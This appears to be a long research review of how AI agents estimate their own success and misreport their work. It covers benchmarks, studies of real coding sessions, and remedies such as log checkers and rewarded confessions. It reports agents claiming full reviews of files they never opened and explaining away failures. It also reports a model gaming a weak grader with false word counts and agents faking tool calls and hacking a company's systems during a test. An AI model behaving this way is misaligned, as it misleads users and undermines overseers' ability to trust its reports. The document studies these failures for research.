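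Comparing two models on the same questions avoids that problem. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last quarter of 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended in September 2024. On questions settled in that quarter, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the better Brier score, 0.136 against 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so its advantage in late 2024 looks like knowledge of the answers.

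### Finding out what a model already knows

Before testing a model for hindsight, researchers need to know whether it has already seen the outcome. They can check by asking about the outcome without giving the model any evidence to reason from. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares jumped after news of a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

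The model's training data ended in December 2023. For later dates, the average probability it gave to "up" or "down" fell almost to zero. For earlier dates, its forecasts from news headlines predicted share prices better on the days it seemed to remember. *HindsightBench* (2026) is a more general audit that its developers have run on 15 models. It estimates when a model's knowledge ends in practice. A full audit of a mid-priced commercial model costs $19 to $30.

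A model can also remember an outcome wrongly. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four recent models about 1,300 settled questions from a prediction market. They compared each model's memory of similar past events with its forecasts on new questions. Forecasts were worst where the model had confidently remembered the wrong result, and only a little worse than usual where it remembered nothing. This is a correlation, and some topics may be hard both to remember and to forecast. But it suggests that anyone asking a model to explain a failed forecast should supply the result rather than rely on the model's memory.

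A model can give too much weight to an outcome and too little to the evidence that came before it. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave models news about questions that were still open and compared their updates with those of forecasters on Metaculus. The models often updated in the right direction, but by far too little. However, the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the crowd may sometimes overreact. If larger models behave similarly, they will miss some outcomes despite having seen the warning signs, and it would be wrong to explain those outcomes as unforeseeable.

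### Asking a fresh copy

Researchers can come close to erasing an outcome from a language model's memory by starting a new conversation that leaves it out, which Fischhoff could not do with his students. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on unfair bias. Their experiments did not involve forecasts, but they also required the model to answer as if it didn't know something.

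They gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions stated the person's race and gender and others left them out. The researchers measured how much this information changed the log-odds of a "yes", meaning the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no". These are the average distances from the answer that the same model gave when it really didn't know:

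| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

Asking the models to imagine not knowing race and gender made things much worse. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, so they had some use for fairness, but they were useless for recovering what the model would have said without that information. Putting a version without race and gender into the same conversation did not fix this either, since the original was still there. GPT-4.1's answers were then 7.25 away from those it gave when it had not seen race and gender at all.

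Next, the researchers gave both models a tool for sending questions to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to answer as if they did not know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 35% of cases and Qwen in only 8%. They also sometimes left a "he" or "she" in the question. The method worked much better when the researchers removed the race and gender information themselves and passed the copy's answer back. The models mostly adopted that answer, and neither showed a significant bias for or against any group.

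Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was harder to remove. The researchers described 60 disputes to GPT-4.1, such as one between roommates about cleaning, and said which side the user was on. A fresh copy then judged each dispute without knowing the user's side. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so the bias was much reduced but did not disappear. A model that could overrule a copy's judgment of the model's failed forecast might be similarly selective, so it would be safer to put the copy's answer straight into the report.

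A user could check any later claim that the search-page agent's disappointing result was "as expected" by giving a fresh copy of the agent everything known on Monday and asking how likely a large speed-up is. This works only if the model's training data ended before the result, because a new conversation doesn't erase what the model learned in training. The agent's original forecast, if saved, is still better evidence, because the copy's estimate is a new forecast and may differ from it.

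Another fresh copy of the model could judge whether the prediction came true. It should see Monday's prediction and the result, with neither presented as its own work. Khullar and colleagues recommend this kind of separation for checking agents' actions, and it removed most of the leniency in their experiments. It is unknown whether it works equally well for failed forecasts.

### The missing experiment

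No published study seems to have shown a model its own failed forecast and then classified the model's explanation. This is surprising, because forecasting benchmarks already collect thousands of dated predictions from models, and most of the questions eventually resolve. Researchers would only have to show each model its forecast and the result, ask whether the forecast was right and why, and have people sort the answers by the defences Tetlock found.

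Experiments of this kind would need to include questions about successful forecasts as well as failed ones, as Tetlock's research did. If a model's answers describe politics as unpredictable as often after hits as after misses, they probably reflect general caution about forecasting rather than an attempt to excuse the misses.

The coders would also need a rule for explanations that blame bad luck. A model that gives events an 80% chance should be wrong about one time in five, so bad luck may be a good explanation for a single miss. The researchers could check that explanation against many forecasts. If the events that a model rates at 80% happen only 60% of the time, it is missing twice as often as it should, and luck is no longer a good explanation for most of the extra misses.

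## Agents' estimates of their own success before and after the work

Researchers have often asked models to forecast whether they will succeed at a task, then checked the forecasts. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and asked other copies of each model how likely the attempt was to succeed. On average, the tasks required changes to 107 lines of code across four files, and an attempt could take about 15 minutes.

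Before the attempt, a copy had only the task description and the existing code. During the attempt, a copy read the log so far when the agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through its steps. After the attempt, a copy read the finished patch (the proposed code change). None of the copies could run the code or see the tests that decided whether a patch worked.

The table shows each model's average estimates before and after the work, and the share of tasks it solved. The column for bug-hunting reviewers comes from separate copies of the models with different instructions.

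| Model | Before the work | After reading the patch | Bug-hunting reviewers | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

Every estimate was far too high. In every column, every model's Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

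Favouritism towards a model's own work explains little of this overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets. The reviewers were also fresh copies that had not written the patches. Using fresh copies worked well for the bug fixes in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, but here the reviewers did barely better than guessing when they judged long patches by reading alone.

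### Estimates made before the work

An agent's estimates can be too high and still tend to be higher for the tasks it solves than for those it fails. When one task that GPT-5.2-Codex solved was paired at random with one it failed, its estimate from before the work was higher for the solved task 62% of the time, and its estimate after reading the patch was higher 58% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The corresponding figures were 64% and 55% for Claude, and 53% and 51% for Gemini.

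The models' apparent advantage when estimating with less information is odd and may not be real. The 95% confidence intervals run from 50% to 75% for GPT's earlier estimates and from 46% to 70% for its later ones, and Claude's overlap just as heavily. None of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models differ in the same direction, but this would happen by chance a quarter of the time if each model were equally likely to differ in either direction.

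If the difference is real, the most likely explanation is that a finished patch looks convincing. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk: it needed the exact name of a setting in another program and couldn't look it up. After reading the patch, a second copy of the model listed what the patch added, wrote that the "logic seems sound" and estimated an 82% chance. It did not mention the risk, which was still there, and the patch failed. This is a single case, which the researchers chose because it illustrates the point.

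An estimate made before the work can also rank tasks reasonably well just by recognising the hard ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model to state its confidence at each step of text-based games. The trained model could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. A patch is mostly evidence about the particular attempt, so a model that is good only at judging difficulty would gain little from reading it. Each model in the programming study made one attempt per task, so the study's data can't separate skill at judging difficulty from skill at judging attempts.

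The agents' confidence fell during the work, even in attempts that went on to succeed. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at the three-quarter mark, which is below its true success rate. The estimate was back at 61% once a reviewer had a finished patch to read. The drop was about as large in successful attempts as in failed ones, and for Claude it was slightly larger in the successful ones (46 points against 38). A user who stopped the runs in which Claude lost the most confidence would therefore have discarded attempts that were going to succeed. The models may have been responding mainly to whether the work looked finished.

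### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

The bug-hunting reviewers read the same patches, but they were told to find problems and gave a probability only after searching. This sometimes worked very well. In a task for the book catalogue OpenLibrary, an ordinary reviewer saw a tidy one-line addition and gave another patch that failed an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, having noticed that a later step would still leave the new field out of the results.

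The instruction improved calibration for all three models. Expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate within groups of similar estimates. It fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini. The searches took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

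For GPT, though, the reviewers' estimates fell almost equally for working patches (11 points on average) and broken ones (12 points), and they ranked the patches no better than before. When a model predicts a 73% success rate and achieves 35%, lowering every estimate by the same amount will improve its calibration, even without any new information about particular patches. A simple mathematical correction to the ordinary reviewers' estimates did much better, with an error of 0.01, but unlike the instruction, it requires a record of how earlier patches turned out.

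The other two models seem to have found some real faults. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for broken patches and 8 for working ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. Both models were also better at ranking working patches above broken ones after the bug search. These differences aren't statistically significant either, so the search is worth trying on high-stakes work but shouldn't be the only check.

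A stricter review might also reject good work. Farrag (2026) measured a similar effect in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, in which six current models reviewed short Python and Java programs. When the models were asked for an explanation and a fix instead of only a verdict, the share of programs labeled correct that they rejected rose from 10.6% to 16.0%. Many of those rejected programs had real defects that the benchmark's tests had missed, and after Farrag corrected the labels, the rise was only from 3.7% to 5.9%. Acting on false alarms can still do damage. Of 121 edits that the models proposed to programs with no known defect, 35 failed the tests or did not run. An instruction to look for bugs puts more pressure on a model to find fault than a request for an explanation does, so it may lead the model to reject more good work.

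Farrag's reviewers also accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs, however the question was phrased. Current models can evidently spot a bug in a short function with a written specification. The programming study used much longer patches and older models to review them.

### Where judgments after the work were better

In simulated homes, models judged their success more accurately after a task than before it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each control a simulated agent through 100 household tasks, such as eating some bread and then lying down. Before each task, the model listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right. Afterwards, it was given the final view of the room and its full history, and it listed the requirements it thought it had met.

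For all eight models, the later lists were more accurate and the calibration error fell, from an average of 0.36 to 0.22. The models still generally overestimated how much they had done, and their confidence was still too high.

Part of the conflict with the programming study disappears when both studies are measured in the same way. The earlier estimates in that study were better at ranking, and in the simulated homes ranking hardly changed. On average, the eight models in the simulated homes gave a correct list higher confidence than an incorrect one about 78% of the time before the task and 80% after it, though three of them got worse. The comparison is loose, because a model that correctly lists what it failed to do counts as right. There is still a difference to explain, since seeing the result made the household agents' judgments more accurate but did little for the patch reviewers.

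One reason is that the researchers deliberately disrupted about half of the runs, for instance by making the agent drop what it was holding. No forecast could have allowed for a particular accident, so the judgment made afterward had an advantage. The researchers did not disrupt the programming tasks.

The household agents could also see the final state, because their last observation included a picture of the room and a text description of their posture, hunger and anything they were holding. A patch reviewer could read the code but not see what it did.

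Programming itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on command-line tasks in which the agent ran commands and saw their output. The models' final confidence was higher for a success than for a failure 79% to 87% of the time. In web research, this figure averaged 85% across five models at the end of the task but no more than 60% at the halfway point, partly because the agents kept switching lines of search. They were still overconfident when they finished, with an average confidence of 65% and a success rate of 31%.

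The type of feedback may also matter. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. After the model was trained to run code, its average confidence in wrong answers to a set of competition maths problems was 0.87, down from 0.97 without the tool. After it was trained to search the web, its average confidence in wrong answers to factual questions was 0.95, up from 0.88. Running code can show the model that its answer is wrong, while a web search will usually return something that seems to support the answer.

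An older study counts against this explanation. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) followed ten models through about 500 software repairs and asked for their confidence after every tool call. The agents had done the work themselves and could see its history, yet only four of the ten ranked successes above failures significantly better at the end than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Seeing the work unfold is evidently not enough for an agent to judge its success well when the deciding tests are hidden, and passing tests it wrote itself may only make it more confident.

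The wording of the question could also contribute, because a list of requirements makes the model consider each one, whereas it can estimate a single probability for a whole patch from a general impression. Knowing more about the task also helps. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their own scores on average, but the error shrank as they received more information, most sharply when that included the protocol.

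*AgentTime* (2026) suggests that overconfidence is common but also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on hidden tests by about 20 points on average when they graded themselves in the same turn as the work. When grading in a separate turn, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, often by more than 10 points.

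Of these explanations, the visible end state and the surprises fit the results best, but no study has varied them while holding the rest constant. Researchers could test this by letting the patch reviewers run the code or by hiding the final view of the room from the household agents.

### Confident, but unaware of the failure

None of this shows a model redescribing a known failure as a success. The qutebrowser reviewer had not seen the failing tests. It applied the right standard, whether the patch solved the task, but reached the wrong answer. Reinterpreting the failure would have required seeing the test results and then arguing that the patch had succeeded by some other standard.

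The two problems also need different remedies. An agent that is unaware of its failure needs better evidence, such as the results of running the code. An agent that explains away a known failure already has the evidence and needs a standard it can't change. Either problem may lead to a false report of completion, so a user can't tell from the report alone which one occurred.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent has an incentive to justify an action it has committed to rather than criticise it. That may be true of agents that grade their own work, but it can't explain why the patch reviewers were overconfident, because they hadn't committed to any action.

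Sometimes an agent misreads evidence it can see. One household agent had to wash its face and then eat some bread. It picked up an aubergine and ate that instead, reporting progress with 99% confidence at the first step and 96% at the second. It explained that it had inferred the bread had been eaten. This was a mistake about the facts, since the agent never argued that an aubergine should count as bread.

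The closest case to reinterpretation comes from *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents attempt AI research. One agent wrote that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the method it was trying to beat scored 3,395. It made such statements after changing the code or starting a job, without first checking the results. When agents did see poor interim results, they blamed the settings or too little training time and did not question the method. Tetlock's experts similarly argued that only their timing was off. Longer training does sometimes improve a weak result, and an agent could test whether it will by deciding in advance how much longer to train before giving up on the method.

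## Agents' final reports compared with the record of their work

An agent can wrongly report success because it never saw the tests that its work failed. A wrong account of its own actions is harder to excuse, because the record of those actions is usually still in its context. Researchers check such an account by comparing it with the transcript. For example, if the agent writes that it read a file, some tool call should have returned text from that file.

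### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues applied this method in OverclaimBench, a set of tests they described in a September 2026 paper. In each run, an agent had to review a folder of files and write a one-page brief, including an account of how it had scoped the review. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each folder.

| Review | Files | A planted defect |
|---|---|---|
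| Security of a billing service | 100 | The service stores full card numbers and returns them on request |
| Cloud infrastructure | 100 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Payments software before a release | 221 | A batch request checks permission for only the first account |
| Mathematical proofs | 240 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| A software team's backlog | 519 | A nightly backup reports success while failing |

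They tested eight commercial models in their makers' own command-line tools: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok-4.6, three versions of GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Four models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash) ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each review 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three reviews of code, which left 1,140 runs. Every folder fit whole in each commercial model's context, so those agents had room to read everything.

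A simple program worked out which files an agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if a tool's output contained at least one line that appears in no other file, even if the line came from a keyword search or from a subagent (a helper started by the main agent). This test is very lenient, since one line out of hundreds is enough. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where agents opened every file, they covered less than half of the lines.

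A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the briefs from the 774 incomplete reviews, along with lists of the opened and unopened files. It classed 409 briefs (52.8%) as falsely claiming a complete review and 213 (27.5%) as not mentioning that the review was incomplete, so 80.4% misled the reader. The other 152 disclosed that the review was incomplete.

Some of the false claims were blatant. One Claude Sonnet 5 agent opened only one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. A Claude Opus 5 agent opened 175 of 221 code files and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". Omissions could be just as misleading. A GPT-5.6-terra agent truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. This is close to reinterpretation, because the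 statement is accurate but most readers would take it to describe a review that did not happen. By contrast, a Claude Opus 5 agent that had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line gave that number and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The share of incomplete reviews that led to misleading briefs ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 runs and falsely claimed a full review in the other 36, while Grok-4.6 usually did not mention the gap (54 briefs) and falsely claimed a full review in only 8.

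The researchers had the judge classify every incomplete review eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether a brief claimed full coverage or didn't address coverage, a distinction that doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. This consistency doesn't establish accuracy, because the judge could make the same mistake all eight times.

A good reviewer might not need to open every file. Someone planning two weeks of work from a backlog might search for urgent items and skip the rest. If that is acceptable, many of the briefs that left out how the agent scoped its review are less serious, although the prompt did ask for this. It doesn't excuse the 409 briefs in which the agent claimed a complete review.

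### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that opened every file. The silent agents missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted their gaps missed the most, at 76.8%, partly because many of them were doing the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot.

Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not, so a false claim is not what makes an agent miss a defect. It does harm afterwards, when the user decides whether to look further, because a user who knows that 113 proofs are unread can go and read them.

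Reading a file does not guarantee an accurate report either. In a side test, the researchers gave a model one defective proof and asked it to sign off on it. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, then certified the proof. It also said that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page.

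### Whether the results generalise

The researchers also ran six of the Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. That is fair for the incomplete reviews, but a user cares about all the reviews. The share of all runs that misled the reader fell from 46% to about 31% because fewer reviews were incomplete.

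These rates come from demanding reviews. Simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers made the folders larger and spread the evidence across files. They tuned the scenarios mainly using Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

Claude Fable 5 was misleading far less often in an easier evaluation. According to Digital Applied (2026), a blog that summarised an Anthropic system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model), it wrote dishonest summaries of failed coding sessions 4.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Claude Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, or 75%. The likely reason for the difference is that a failed test appears in the session, whereas an agent can notice a file it never opened only by comparing what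 it read with what was there.

A newer model can be less honest than earlier ones. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often goes along with some system prompts that ask for claims it knows to be false. That result measures obedience to dishonest instructions, but an agent can also overclaim without being told to.

### What a report of completion is worth

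*Multi-step SWE*, from November 2026, covers newer models and addresses a harder question, whether the finished work passes tests the agent never saw. Its 69 programming projects each have 5 to 15 steps, and every step is a request involving hours of work on the agent's own earlier code. The nine models were Grok 4.7, MiMo 2.6 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

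Agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed, but also in 52% of those they failed. Since the two rates are so close, such a report carries little information. Suppose a user thinks beforehand that success and failure are equally likely. After a report of completion with no stated shortcoming, the chance of success is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

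The report raises the user's estimate from 50% to 58%. In the study, agents passed only 35% of steps, and the same report raised the chance that a step had passed from 35% to 43%. A user who accepted every such report would have been wrong about 57% of the time.

The value of a report depends on the model. For three of the nine, the researchers give both the overall failure rate and the failure rate when the agent reported no shortcoming, which is enough to work out what such a report would do for a user who started at even odds:

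| Model | Steps passed | Passed when it reported no shortcoming | Chance of success, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 74% | about 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 62% | about 63% |
| Grok 4.7 | 14% | 18% | about 58% |

Much of the 74% for Claude Opus 5.5 reflects the quality of its work, because it passed 57% of its steps. Its reports are still the most informative of the three. It named specific gaps in 68% of the steps it failed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and no more than 37% for any other model.

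Many of the wrong reports probably came from agents that didn't know they had failed. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. One project was a program for laying out web pages. Its public tests included two for a feature called floats and its hidden tests included 22, so a Claude Fable 5.1 agent passed every public test while getting floats wrong. The grading was also strict. In the projects about speeding up existing code, 88.2% of the failed steps produced correct output but missed the required speed. Reporting such a step as complete is a less serious error than an agent claiming to have read 239 proofs it never opened.

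Other agents saw evidence of failure and explained it away. A DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because code from the previous release returned the same value, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Agents rarely ran short of time; only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the limit.

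### Reports from real use

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers chose, whereas *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary work, using logs of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from September 2024 to April 2026. A model searched the logs and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that an upload had succeeded when the next message showed that it had failed.

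Smyth and colleagues cite this figure, which is easy to misread as a share of sessions. There were about 3,640 such episodes, so even if each came from a different session, they would appear in at most 18% of sessions. The count includes only problems that developers noticed and complained about in the chat, so it misses any they fixed silently or never found.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes from February 2025 to April 2026. Misreporting may still have become less frequent, because the overall rate of episodes per developer message fell over the same period. The growth in share was not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions. Misreporting was a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.66%, against 20.36% in code editors), and command-line sessions became more common, which may explain part of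 the trend.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user had not expected. The model found 6,623 cases, of which 10.3% involved an agent reporting actions it had not taken. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it.

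Counts of complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which of 23 kinds of failure they had encountered. The ranking of failures by experience had almost no correlation with their ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Users' recall was no better a guide until they read concrete scenarios. Nobody mentioned excessively flattering or apologetic agents when asked to recall a failure, but 81% of those asked about this behavior had encountered it. Users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, and they rated false reports of actions as both serious and hard to notice.

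Yang and colleagues give the most detailed picture of what false reports contain. They began with the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had found and kept those in which the agent admitted the error after the user challenged it. They could establish what had gone wrong in 339 claims:

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent announced that all changes were in place, but some controls on the page still worked the old way |
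| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new release healthy because of a check on an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two kinds. They cover only errors that a user caught and an agent conceded, so they don't measure how common each kind is among all false reports. A user can easily see that a button is missing but may never find out that an explanation was wrong. Reinterpretation is especially likely to be missing from a sample like this, since a user who accepts the new standard has no reason to challenge the report.

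The best evidence of how often reports contain false or unsupported claims comes from a separate sample of sessions, which Yang and colleagues chose at random, whether or not they included a complaint. They found at least one such claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports and three or more in 13.1%. The 37.24% figure could be too low, because the researchers did not count claims they couldn't resolve. It also may not apply elsewhere, because all the sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs.

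Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages (median 3) to deal with a false report, and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes (median 5.6) working on the problem.

### Why training might produce overclaims

The leading explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. On an easy task, an agent can simply do the work and report it truthfully. On a long or tedious task, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. A grader that reads only the final answer may score a confident false report higher than an honest account of a partial result.

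Smyth and colleagues point out that the same behaviour could arise without a grader rewarding false claims. If the training tasks were easy enough for the model to finish every time, every claim of completion would have been true. The model could have learned to aim for claiming completion rather than for completing the task, and nobody would notice until it met a harder task. This explanation suggests training on harder tasks, whereas a grader that rewards false claims needs access to the transcript. The OverclaimBench results are consistent with both explanations.

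Some direct evidence supports the first explanation. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and they still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. There is no version without the training to compare them with, so nobody can say whether it helped. But training a model to admit that a task is impossible evidently doesn't guarantee that it will admit leaving a possible task unfinished.

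### Checking claims against the log

The most direct remedy is to check the report before the user relies on it. Some checks don't require a model. For example, a coding tool could automatically run OverclaimBench's file count and print "175 of 221 files opened" under the agent's report.

Other claims need interpretation. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a report and the transcript up to that point. The model lists the claims it can check, compares each with the record and gives its evidence. The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports and compared it with the same model given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the simple request, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, compared with 79%. In one case, an agent claimed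 to have built a list with "infinite scroll", and FaithDetector found that users had to press a "Load more" button.

That is a large improvement, but the same researchers wrote the checker's guidelines and the labels it had to match, so both may contain the same mistakes. FaithDetector also missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. A company that trained agents to pass an imperfect checker might get agents that are good at evading it.

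Checking an agent's report against a log is only as reliable as the log itself. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while trying to cheat on a security test, hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The log therefore needs to be recorded by software that the agent cannot access.

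Agents could also write reports that are easier to check. Yang and colleagues suggest that a claim of success should state which version it covers, how that version was tested and what remains unverified. The agent that tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program could have said so, and added that it had not yet tried the real one. Penalising only false claims would encourage agents to claim as little as possible, so the researchers also propose giving graders an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report on the same work, and checking that they prefer the accurate one.

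### Rewarding admissions separately

If honest admissions lower a model's score, training will discourage them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

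*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model is asked to confess, telling the truth is usually easier than lying again, even though a model that can fool one grader can perhaps fool another. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. Cheating is then more likely to be rewarded. When the model confesses, it could try to trick the grader again, with the same 50% chance of success, or it could show how it cheated. If the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time, the model is more likely to be rewarded for admitting that it cheated.

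OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak grader. The tasks required sentences with an exact number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the grader increasingly accepted these false counts. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of the model's failures.

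In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI defines it, this seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have left 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training, and found that a model that had misbehaved was more likely afterwards to state outright that it had broken an instruction. Results appeared to get worse on one test, for deliberately underperforming. In most of those confessions, the model admitted to wrong answers but not to its motive.

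Almost all the failures to confess in the original study happened when the model was confused about its instructions or didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions would therefore do little when an agent stops because the public tests passed, without realising its work is wrong. They seem better suited to cases where an agent skipped files, because the transcript already contains the evidence. OpenAI's tests covered problems such as cheating, rule-breaking and invented facts, so it is unclear how well the method works for long reviews or failed forecasts.

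An agent could also reinterpret its prediction in a confession, because it writes the list of instructions after finishing the work. The search-page agent could list "make the search page faster" and truthfully confirm that it had done so, leaving out the word "much" and the deadline. The grader scores the list for completeness, but it can detect these omissions only if it has Monday's prediction. Whoever requests the confession should paste in the original prediction and require the agent to address its exact wording.

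## Success criteria that change during the work

A report can match the transcript in every detail and still describe success at something the user never asked for. The largest body of evidence on this problem comes from agents doing scientific research, where the agent often has to decide what counts as an answer.

In August 2026, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* introduced AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 research transcripts from eight agent systems that each attempted 100 tasks once. Each task was based on a different published study. It described what the field already believed and what remained unexplained, but left out the study's method and findings. Thirty tasks also set an explicit score to improve. The agents worked alone, from forming a hypothesis to writing a paper and reviewing it.

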